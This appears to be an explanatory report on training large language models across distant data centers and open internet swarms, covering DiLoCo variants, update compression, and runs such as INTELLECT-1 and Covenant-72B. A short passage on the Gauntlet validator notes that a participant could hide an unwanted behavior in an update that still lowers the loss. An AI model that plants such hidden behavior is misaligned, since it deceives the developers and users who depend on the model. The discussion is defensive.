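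Data parallelism is also not always the best way to divide a run between sites. Li and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts on 128 chips in two clusters with a very limited connection. Training was 49 percent faster when they put different layers in each cluster than when they used data parallelism. Adding experts makes the gradient larger, but not the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Data parallelism was faster for an ordinary model with large batches.

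Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work for the fiber manufacturer Corning, got a much more pessimistic result when they simulated training a model the size of GPT-3 on 8,192 chips in two data centers. At 1,000 kilometers, training on NVIDIA's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 300 meters. Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels about 50 percent faster, reduced this to 17 times. They conclude that the best distance between two sites is 10 to 100 kilometers.

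The Corning result probably disagrees with NVIDIA's because of the number of separate exchanges. Papavasileiou and colleagues simulated a system that synchronizes the gradient layer by layer in fairly small messages, each of which is delayed. Over 1,000 kilometers, a thousand consecutive exchanges would add five seconds, while a single exchange of the same data would add five milliseconds. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated ring of 1,024 chips that made 62 exchanges per step. The Corning result therefore shows a problem with running software designed for a single building over long distances, rather than a general limit on distance.

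*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes installing programmable chips along the network route to copy and add up updates as they pass through. It argues that training should stay as close to synchronous as possible, but that ordinary long-distance links are too slow and uneven for this.

Equipment makers are more optimistic. DriveNets, which supplied the network for the 83-kilometer link, found that training across it ran almost as fast as at a single site. Google Cloud says it can connect more than one million of its chips at several sites into one training cluster, compared with 134,000 in one data center. The one-million figure is a stated capacity, not a measurement from a training run.

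### What the sites need

Synchronous training favors large sites. In Epoch AI's design, every site needs two links of 6 petabits per second, whatever its size, because the whole gradient has to pass through it. The smallest site, at 300 megawatts, has enough network ports for about 44 petabits per second. At that ratio, a site below roughly 80 megawatts would have too few ports to fill both links. A smaller model or less frequent synchronization would lower this minimum, but a run like this could not simply be split among thousands of server rooms. Epoch AI says using more than 1,000 sites would require different techniques and bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

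To operate as one system, the sites also need compatible software and a shared plan for dividing each batch. A single company can arrange this internally, but independent operators would have to agree on it in advance, so all of them would probably know that their machines were part of a larger run.

Building and connecting these sites leaves evidence. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a contract with a utility and usually a new grid connection. Long cables need rights of way and, according to Patel and colleagues, an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighboring data centers and dug new trenches for fiber to build one cluster of 129,000 chips. Digging isn't always necessary, since Microsoft built part of its AI network from cables it had acquired years earlier, but a company without such cables would have to buy or lease them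 from someone else. An observer could learn from this evidence that large sites are connected, but not which model they are training or whether they are training one together.

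## How can sites synchronize less often without producing a worse model?

Data centers that combine their gradients at every step need enormous bandwidth. They need far less if each one trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before they synchronize the copies. Existing connections between data centers can then be enough. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, so the final model differs from the one a single cluster would have produced. In Google's tests with up to eight copies, which were much smaller than a frontier run, the models were mostly about as good as conventionally trained ones or slightly worse.

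### Training alone between synchronizations

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It comes from federated learning, which trains a model on data that has to stay on people's devices. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, a server sends the current model to the devices, each device trains it for several steps on its own data, and the server averages the results. DiLoCo replaces the devices with data centers.

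Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure. M copies of the model start with the same parameters. Each copy takes H training steps on its own share of the text, with no contact between the copies. These are the inner steps, and an inner optimizer, usually a standard one called AdamW, turns each gradient into a change in the parameters. After H steps the copies differ, because each has trained on different text. The sites then average the changes and use the average to update the shared model:

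Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ₁) + (θ_old − θ₂) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old denotes the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies' parameters at the end. OuterOpt is a second optimizer that treats the average change Δ as a gradient. It subtracts a multiple of Δ from θ_old, and every copy starts the next round from the result.

Suppose that one parameter starts at 1.00 and that four copies of the model move it to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. Simple averaging would lower the parameter by the average change, 0.07, to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which adds part of the changes from earlier rounds to the current one. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, the optimizer moves it below 0.93. Douillard and colleagues found that this optimizer produced much better models than simple averaging.

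The justification for this is mostly practical. Charles and colleagues point out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the theory behind ordinary training doesn't fully apply.

A round takes about as much computation as H steps of ordinary training on the same text, so only the communication changes, and the formula 6 × N × D still gives the size of the run. For example, if a model of 70 billion parameters has copies at two sites connected at 5 gigabits per second, an update at 16 bits per parameter is 1,120 gigabits and takes 224 seconds to send in one direction. Each training step would take 10 seconds if each site had about 420 chips like those in Meta's Llama 3 cluster and processed 4 million tokens per step.

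If the sites synchronized at every step, each 10 seconds of computation would require 224 seconds of communication, and the run would take more than 23 times as long as the computation alone. If they synchronize every 100 steps instead, they compute for 1,000 seconds and then communicate for 224, which adds 22 percent to the computation time. These figures assume that the two sites send their updates to each other at the same time. Sending the updates to a central server and back could take twice as long.

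### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but it doesn't reduce the peak. The link is idle for 1,000 seconds, then carries the whole model at once while all the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronizing them in turn, with each fragment still synchronized once every H steps.

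In the example, the developer could divide the model into 100 fragments of 700 million parameters each and send one per step. A fragment would take 2.24 seconds to send, well within a 10-second step. The link would carry as much data as before, but spread evenly across the steps.

The copies also keep training while a fragment is on its way. A site sends its version of the fragment, continues for a few steps, and receives the merged version when it is ready. Communication then adds almost no time, as long as the link can keep up. A small drawback is that the merged version doesn't include what the site did to that fragment in the meantime. For two copies and delays of ten steps or more, Douillard and colleagues found that blending the local and merged versions helped. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) found that overwriting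 the local version entirely worked best with more copies, since any one copy then contains less of what the group has learned.

How the developer divides the model matters little for quality. The original method kept whole layers together. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team instead sorted individual blocks of parameters into 24 fragments of roughly equal size, which lowers peak traffic. The team trained a model of 2 billion parameters with this method and with each of two alternatives, and none of the three gave consistently better scores.

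### Compressing the updates

A site can also send less data about each parameter. The most common way is quantization, which represents each number with fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the 70-billion-parameter update shrinks to 280 gigabits and takes 56 seconds to send.

| Method | Time to send an update | Computation between updates | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 224 seconds | 10 seconds | 2,240% |
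| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 224 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 22% |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 56 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 5.6% |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits, in fragments during training | 56 seconds in total | 1,000 seconds | Almost none |

In the last case, the link would carry an average of 0.28 gigabits per second in each direction. But this result depends on how fast the sites are. With ten times as many chips and the same batch, a site would finish its 100 steps in 100 seconds, and sending the update would still take 56 seconds, more than half of that time. The developer could still send the update while the site computes, but with much less room for delays.

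Precision can be reduced only so far before the model gets much worse. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with four levels of precision, while simulating frequent hardware failures. At 4 bits, the loss on new text was only 0.09 percent higher than at 16 bits. At 2 bits it was 32 percent higher, and at 1 bit it was 83 percent higher. The average score on text benchmarks was 55.4 at 16 bits, 55.3 at 4 bits and 42.6 at 2 bits. Vision scores fell even at 4 bits, from 36.6 to 34.4, although one erratic benchmark accounted for more than half the drop.

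Sites can also compress an update through sparsification, sending only its largest entries or a random selection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains how developers use error feedback to limit the damage from both kinds of compression. Each site records the difference between what it computed and what it sent, and adds that difference to the next update. Suppose a site can send only whole numbers and one entry is 0.4 in every round. Without error feedback, the site would round it to zero each time, and the change would never reach the other copies. With error feedback, the site sends 0 in the first round and carries over 0.4. In the second round the entry comes to 0.8, so the site sends 1 and carries over −0.2.

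Developers can combine these techniques. SparseLoCo, the method used to train the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, adds sparsification and quantization to DiLoCo. According to Epoch AI, Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. DeMo, a related method from the startup Nous Research, sends the larger changes first and lets small ones accumulate until they are large enough to send. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension of DeMo on language and vision tasks. The extension ran substantially faster than training with full gradient synchronization and reached a similar loss.

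### Letting sites run at their own pace

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo save bandwidth, but the copies still have to stay in step, so if one site slows down or fails, the others soon have to wait for it. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team removed this dependence in 2026. Each copy of the model belongs to a "learner", a group of chips that trains on its own share of the text and never waits for other learners. A central program, the synchronizer, holds the shared version of the model. The synchronizer does little arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

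After every step, each learner reports to the synchronizer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchronizer collects that fragment only from the learners that have reported, merges their versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result. It needs only a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, to do this. In most of the experiments, the quorum was a single learner.

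Because learners run at different speeds, some will have done more work than others by the time the synchronizer merges their versions. It weights each one by this formula:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor gives more weight to learners that processed more text. The second, the average batch size, gives more weight to learners that processed their text in fewer, larger steps. Suppose that learner A has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, B 12 million in 12 steps because it was offline half the time, and C 12 million in 24 steps because it has fewer chips. With tokens in millions, their weights are 24, 12 and 6. B counts twice as much as C, although both processed the same amount of text.

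The team also changed how the synchronizer averages the learners' changes to the model. It found that, for most of the model, these changes were almost at right angles to each other. The average of eight perpendicular changes of equal length is only about 35 percent as long as each one, because the length of the sum of M such changes grows only with the square root of M. Adding learners would therefore shrink the update and force the developer to retune the outer optimizer. To avoid this, the team averaged the lengths and directions separately, then combined them. In a test with 16 learners, using this method for everything except the model's vocabulary table raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

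Merging updates without waiting for more learners lowered the model's vision score. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, the slowest 18 percent behind the fastest, and added further variation in speed. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one, meaning that the synchronizer could merge as soon as one learner was ready, that rose to 100 percent. But the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the synchronizer often merged only one learner's work. The team then had the synchronizer wait briefly for more learners after reaching a quorum, using only the spare time before the learners needed the result. The vision score recovered to 37.0, the text score was slightly higher than with all eight, and the chips stayed fully busy.

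A learner that has been offline for a long time must first copy a recent version of the model and the inner optimizer's state from another learner. Together, these are about three times the size of the model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the transfer would take about 11 minutes at 5 gigabits per second. The other learners would keep training during that time, whereas under ordinary data parallelism they would have to stop until the new copy was ready.

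This makes it practical to use machines that are free for only part of the day. The team simulated a run in which four learners were always available and up to 12 more joined during periods that covered half of the computation. With all 12 extra learners, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62 percent as long as with the original four alone, which is close to the best possible result, while data parallelism took 80 percent as long. With only four extra learners, Decoupled DiLoCo saved a quarter of the time and data parallelism saved none.

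### Google's tests

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's main experiment compared its method with data parallelism on 5-billion-parameter models that used a lighter version of Google's Gemma 4 design. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens of text and images. The Decoupled DiLoCo runs used eight learners and split the model into 24 fragments, with one fragment due to be synchronized at every step.

The team trained the models on thousands of chips at most. To test how the method would handle failures in a much larger fleet, the team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the fleet. Whenever a simulated chip failed, the real training run lost a corresponding part of its batch until the chip recovered. The benchmark scores therefore come from real models, while the figures for useful time and bandwidth come from simulations.

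| Measure | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 | Trained models |
| Vision score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 | Trained models |
| Text score, frequent failures | 69.7 | 69.8 | Trained models, simulated failures |
| Vision score, frequent failures | 59.4 | 58.6 | Trained models, simulated failures |
| Useful time, frequent failures | 58% | 88% | Simulation |
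| Bandwidth needed between eight data centers | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation |

The scores are nearly equal. Useful time is the share of the fleet's capacity that goes into training steps, so a run that would take 100 days with data parallelism would take about 66 with Decoupled DiLoCo. The data parallelism in this comparison is elastic, meaning that it drops failed chips and continues, as Google's system did for Gemini 2.5. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives 27 percent for data parallelism instead of 58 because it uses a version without elasticity, which is a weaker baseline than the system Google already had.

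Much of the advantage comes from dividing the fleet. A failure interrupts only one learner, so a fleet of eight 150,000-chip learners loses about as much time as a single 150,000-chip cluster. The simulation gives 88 percent in both cases. The benefit therefore depends on scale, and a developer with a few thousand reliable chips would gain much less.

The bandwidth figures are for a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and communication limited to 5 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs about 236 times less bandwidth than data parallelism. Sending one of 24 fragments per step reduces the bandwidth by a factor of 24, and using 4 bits instead of 16 reduces it by another factor of four. Most of the remaining reduction presumably comes from giving each fragment two full steps to arrive. At 16 bits, the method would need 3.3 gigabits per second. With five-second steps, it needs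 0.17 gigabits per second at 4 bits, compared with 40 for data parallelism.

Google also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. According to Douillard, the connections between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can supply. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because each synchronization fitted within a training step.

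Douillard says that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The comparison is valid but puts data parallelism at a disadvantage, because it had to use the same slow links. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. NVIDIA's experiment between Chicago and Virginia showed that synchronous training can work well with a suitable connection. The four-region test is more useful as evidence that a developer can do without such a connection. But the team reports no benchmark scores for the model from this run, only the run's speed, so the evidence on quality has to come from its other experiments.

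With mixture-of-experts models that used 2.8 billion parameters per token, Decoupled DiLoCo and data parallelism again scored about the same. This result was uncertain beforehand because such models have to spread their work evenly among the experts, and each learner could balance only its own share. In shorter runs, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower than data parallelism on vision at all three sizes tested, by 0.6 points at 2 billion parameters, 2.1 at 5 billion and 0.9 at 9 billion. Longer training seems to remove the difference. When the 2-billion-parameter model's training was extended from 26 billion tokens to 1.3 trillion, Decoupled DiLoCo overtook data parallelism on both text and vision.

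The team also checked whether Decoupled DiLoCo models respond as well as conventional ones to later training on more specific skills. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a set of math problems and the conventional one 23.8, but on a test of general knowledge it scored 18.6 and the conventional one 21.4. The two were about equal on coding. Such large differences in both directions probably come more from noise in the tests than from the training method.

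### How much quality does each extra copy cost?

Charles and colleagues studied this question most systematically. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one to eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They tuned the settings for each combination, then used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how the loss differed from that of ordinary data parallelism with the same model and amount of text. A positive number means a worse model.

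| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More copies make the model worse, but the effect shrinks as the model grows. With two copies, it disappears at a few billion parameters.

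Loss falls so slowly with scale that closing a gap of even 1 percent can take a lot of computation. Epoch AI interprets these results as meaning that a developer who goes from one copy to eight would need about 1.5 times as much compute to get an equally good model. The extra compute depends on the size of the model. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data-parallel runs, a 3.9 percent gap at 35 million parameters corresponds to about 2.2 times the compute, and a 1.1 percent gap at 2.4 billion to about 1.25 times. Epoch AI's figure fits models of a few hundred million parameters and may be too pessimistic for larger ones.

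The results with four copies make the trend look less encouraging. The gap stopped shrinking between 4 and 10 billion parameters. According to the simplest fitted curves, four copies should have overtaken data parallelism at about 4 billion, but they were still slightly behind at 10 billion. The settings for those larger models were predicted, so better tuning might have closed the gap, or the benefit of size may level off.

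Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication but still applies the outer optimizer every 30 steps. It beat ordinary data parallelism at every model size. Part of DiLoCo's performance therefore comes from its second optimizer, which a developer with one large data center could use too. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies were 1.1 percent worse than ordinary data parallelism but 1.5 percent worse than the single copy, which is the fairer measure of how much splitting harms the model.

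Model quality also depends on the number of steps between synchronizations. The longer the copies train alone, the further they drift apart, and the less their average resembles the update that closely synchronized copies would have made. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats this drift as the method's central limitation. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results, apparently because the outer optimizer doesn't suit such frequent use. At longer intervals, quality declined slightly as the interval grew, and less for larger models. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments used intervals of up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality.

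DiLoCo can help a developer use more chips. Charles and colleagues found that it works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, and that the best batch size grows with the number of model copies. Larger batches can let a run finish in fewer steps, which may be worth a small loss of quality even where bandwidth is plentiful.

All of this concerns small numbers of copies, and whether the cost stays modest with thousands of them is much less certain.

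### From experiments to frontier models

The tests were also small compared with current training runs. The largest in Google's comparison, with 5 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The main phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training took over 300 times as much, and Grok 4 took more than 10,000 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. If the effect of model size continues, low-communication training should work better at the frontier than in these tests. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team makes this argument and adds that the largest runs would also benefit most because they have the most failures. The results with four copies at 10 billion parameters are a reason to wait for larger tests before relying on this argument.

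Google has not publicly connected Decoupled DiLoCo with any Gemini model. Douillard calls it practical for "production-level" training, but the examples in the announcement are the Gemma 4 experiments and the 12-billion-parameter run. Miller, in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (July 2026), still described it as research into using idle capacity across Google's data centers.

Google has less need to save bandwidth than most developers because it owns a private network between its sites. It seems at least as interested in the method's other benefits, such as surviving failures, combining old and new chips in one run, and using machines that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI likewise names fault tolerance and the reuse of older hardware as a key motive for Google DeepMind's and Meta's research in this area.

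## Can independent operators train one model together?

Independent operators have already trained several language models together over the internet. The largest model they have fully trained, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. Like distant data centers with slow connections, these projects need low-communication methods. They also have to cope with participants who leave without warning, own very different machines, or cheat.

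### What changes when the machines have different owners

A project with many contributors can't count on any particular machine, whereas a company that trains in its own data centers knows which chips it has and can replace one that breaks. In a 2026 training run by the startup Pluralis Research, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). With standard training software, a single departure would stop the whole job, but Pluralis's software lets the remaining machines finish the training step without the missing one.

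The machines also differ in speed. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) compares two common graphics chips, one of which takes about five times as long as the other to process the same data. Pluralis therefore sends more work to faster machines. At first it also gave new arrivals priority to measure their speed. But slow machines that kept leaving and rejoining took work away from fast ones, so Pluralis moved new arrivals to the back of the queue.

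Cheating is a problem mainly where projects pay for contributions. A participant can send random numbers instead of a gradient, copy someone else's update, or register several times and submit the same work under each name. Others may want to wreck the run. In June 2025, the company Macrocosmos let anyone join a training run for a 15-billion-parameter model, but the run collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

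The obvious way to catch cheating is to repeat a participant's computation and compare the results, but this takes as much computing as the original work. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) points out that the results may also differ slightly even when nobody has cheated, because chips round numbers and add them in different orders. Long suggests checking only some of the work and requiring participants to put down a deposit, which they would lose if caught cheating.

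### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

The startup Prime Intellect avoided most of these problems with INTELLECT-1 in 2024 by admitting only participants it had approved. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 nodes took part at a time, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Training used DiLoCo, with 100 steps between synchronizations and updates compressed to 8 bits per parameter. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) cites about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronization per round, so the chips were computing about 82 percent of the time.

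The resulting model, INTELLECT-1, was weak. It scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four answer choices per question, where guessing would score 25. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but trained on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favorably, about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount of compute. However, Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming, so it is an odd comparison for a general model.

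Nous Research followed in 2025 with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that it trained with approved participants using its own DeMo method, which synchronizes after every step. Consilience trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out to almost five times INTELLECT-1's compute by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Yet it scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its 24.2 percent on MMLU was no better than guessing.

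This result is weak evidence about whether DeMo works at this size. The two models differ in their data and design as well as their training method. Lidin and colleagues, who work on a competing project, also tested a checkpoint from the first Consilience run and described the Consilience project as ongoing.

### Dividing the layers among participants

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience both required every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out almost anyone with a single consumer graphics card. Pluralis instead uses pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only a few layers, but participants then have to exchange activations constantly. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model, Snewin calculates that the activations for one passage of text take about 5 seconds to send from one layer to the next at 100 megabits per second. Sending them through all 32 layers takes almost three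 minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes.

Pluralis designs the network so that activations can be described with fewer numbers, an approach it calls Protocol Models. Describing a point in a room takes three numbers, but if everyone knows that the point lies on a particular sheet of paper, two are enough and nothing is lost. Similarly, Pluralis forces the outputs of all layers into one small subspace that every participant knows. Each participant sends only the position within that subspace, and the next participant reconstructs the full activations. This reduces traffic by a factor of about 100, which cuts the 5-second transfer to 0.05 seconds.

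The restriction could make a model less capable, but Snewin reports performance similar to that of ordinary models at 8 billion parameters. Pluralis then tried the method in a public run called Node-0, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model for just over three weeks. The run had 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Its loss stayed close to that of a comparison run carried out in one place.

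Node-0 processed only 36 billion tokens, less than 4 percent as many as INTELLECT-1, so it served more to test the system than to produce a useful model. Several participants held copies of the same layers and had to average their gradients, but these exchanges often failed, and some machines reached only 10 percent of the others. As a result, their copies became increasingly different. Pluralis limited this drift by having the machines average some of the parameters directly, once every five steps.

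### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was the first open run to produce a large model of reasonable quality. Covenant AI, the company behind it, let anyone contribute without approval and paid for useful work through the Bittensor blockchain. Covenant-72B was announced on March 10, 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

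Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Cruz, whose company runs a rival project on the same blockchain, says renting eight costs about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join on those terms. The run had about 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or roughly three months, so renting the chips for the whole run would have cost about $110,000. Anyone was allowed to take part, but the participants were in effect small data center operators.

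At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and the true number may be higher because a blockchain account can change hands. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the system used 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. Covenant AI had to extend its schedule partway through because there were too few participants to reach the target number of tokens in time.

#### How SparseLoCo compresses the updates

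In each round, every participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, SparseLoCo. A participant first calculates how much each parameter has changed and adds 95 percent of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds. It then divides the results into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its approximate value and 12 bits for its position in the block.

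SparseLoCo doesn't use DiLoCo's momentum because the unsent changes carry information from one round to the next, which has a similar effect. In tests with a 512-million-parameter model, eight copies and 15 steps per round, SparseLoCo's best setting reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training. Each SparseLoCo update was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo.

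Covenant AI compressed more heavily than the best setting in the test, sending one entry in 64 instead of one in 32. With 16 copies of the small model, sending one in 64 was about as good as DiLoCo at 15 steps per round (2.76 against 2.77) but worse at 50 steps (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B used 30 steps, so the compression probably reduced quality somewhat, although Sarfi and colleagues didn't run the comparison at 72 billion parameters.

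#### Did the updates fit through the connection?

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They say that no node exceeded 110 megabits per second for uploads or 500 for downloads. These figures don't fit together:

72.7 billion parameters × 1/64 × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes per update

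At 110 megabits per second, uploading an update takes 145 seconds. Each participant also had to download about 16 updates from the others, which takes about 8.5 minutes at 500 megabits per second. At these speeds, communication would have taken more than ten minutes per round, and the chips would have been computing only about 65 percent of the time.

The figures fit much better if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips. Uploading would then take 18 seconds and downloading 64, close to the reported total of 70 seconds if the two overlapped a little. But Lidin and colleagues give the limit per node, and Sarfi and colleagues attribute the same figures to measurements on a "test node" with a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither paper mentions a limit per chip. If the 70-second figure is right, a participant needed a download speed of at least 3.6 gigabits per second, which is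 ordinary for a data center but far faster than most home connections.

#### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Because anyone could join, Covenant AI needed a way to reject useless or harmful updates. It used Gauntlet, a system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In Gauntlet, a participant called a validator first runs quick checks that each update arrived on time, has the right format, and comes from a participant whose copy of the model still matches the validator's own.

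The validator then picks a few participants at random and tests how much each one's update helps:

improvement = loss of the current model − loss after applying the update

The validator measures both losses on the same random sample of text. The size of the improvement varies a lot from round to round, so the validator uses it only to rank the participants it has tested together. It uses these rankings to keep a long-term rating of each participant, much like a chess rating.

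To catch copying, Gauntlet gives each participant its own text to train on in each round, and the validator also measures the improvement on that text. Models improve most on text they have just trained on, so if an update lowers the loss by 0.010 on the participant's assigned text and by 0.004 on random text, the participant has probably done the work. An update copied from another participant would, on average, lower the loss equally on both. The validator keeps a running score of these comparisons and multiplies it by the rating. The updates with the highest results go into the shared model.

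In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, payment grew with the square of the score. If scores were proportional to computing power, one participant with ten chips would earn ten times as much as ten participants with one chip each would earn together. The rule discourages people from registering under many names, but it also favors large operators.

Gauntlet tests whether an update is useful, which does not guarantee that it is honest. According to the 2025 paper, the system can miss some malicious behavior, and a single bad update can do harm before the validator downgrades its sender. Covenant AI rescaled unusually large updates so that none could dominate the average, but this would not stop a participant from hiding an unwanted behavior in an update that also lowered the loss.

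#### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Meta's Llama 2 70B and with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360. Both comparison models were trained in conventional clusters. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B (1.1 trillion tokens) | K2 (1.4 trillion) | Llama 2 70B (2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
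| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

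Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 70B on two, with less than 60 percent of Llama 2 70B's compute. But the models also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU comes entirely from a short final phase on 14 billion tokens of better text, including examples of instructions. Before that phase, it scored 62.5, below both K2 and Llama 2 70B.

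Both comparison models are old. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned for 2026.

#### A run in full view

Covenant-72B was far more public than any company's training run. Participants stored their updates with the cloud company Cloudflare and posted the location and access details publicly on the blockchain. An outsider could have downloaded the updates, seen when each one arrived and counted the accounts that sent them. Lidin and colleagues took their figure of 70 participants from the blockchain. But Bittensor doesn't ask participants to identify themselves, so the records don't show which people or companies were behind the accounts.

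### Runs since Covenant-72B

Two later runs divided the layers among participants, as Node-0 had. In about mid-2026, Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 48 chips in five US data centers. It rented each chip separately, using several providers. Cruz reports that training ran about 65 percent as fast as it would have on chips in one place, not counting pauses to synchronize. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Orion-100B therefore had by far the least training of these models, although it has the most parameters. The run was closed to outsiders. It is a small, openly announced example of the arrangement that most concerns regulators, in which one developer rents chips from several companies to train one model.

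Pluralis went further with Pluralis-8B in July 2026. Over 40 days, 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, 14 times as many as Node-0. Each participant held one of seven groups of layers. Avraham and colleagues report that the system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster, and that its final loss was close to that of a centralized run. In smaller tests, training tolerated tenfold differences in machine speed, and results worsened only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in averaging.

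| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (6 × N × D) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 approved nodes at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants only |
| Node-0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 303, open to anyone |
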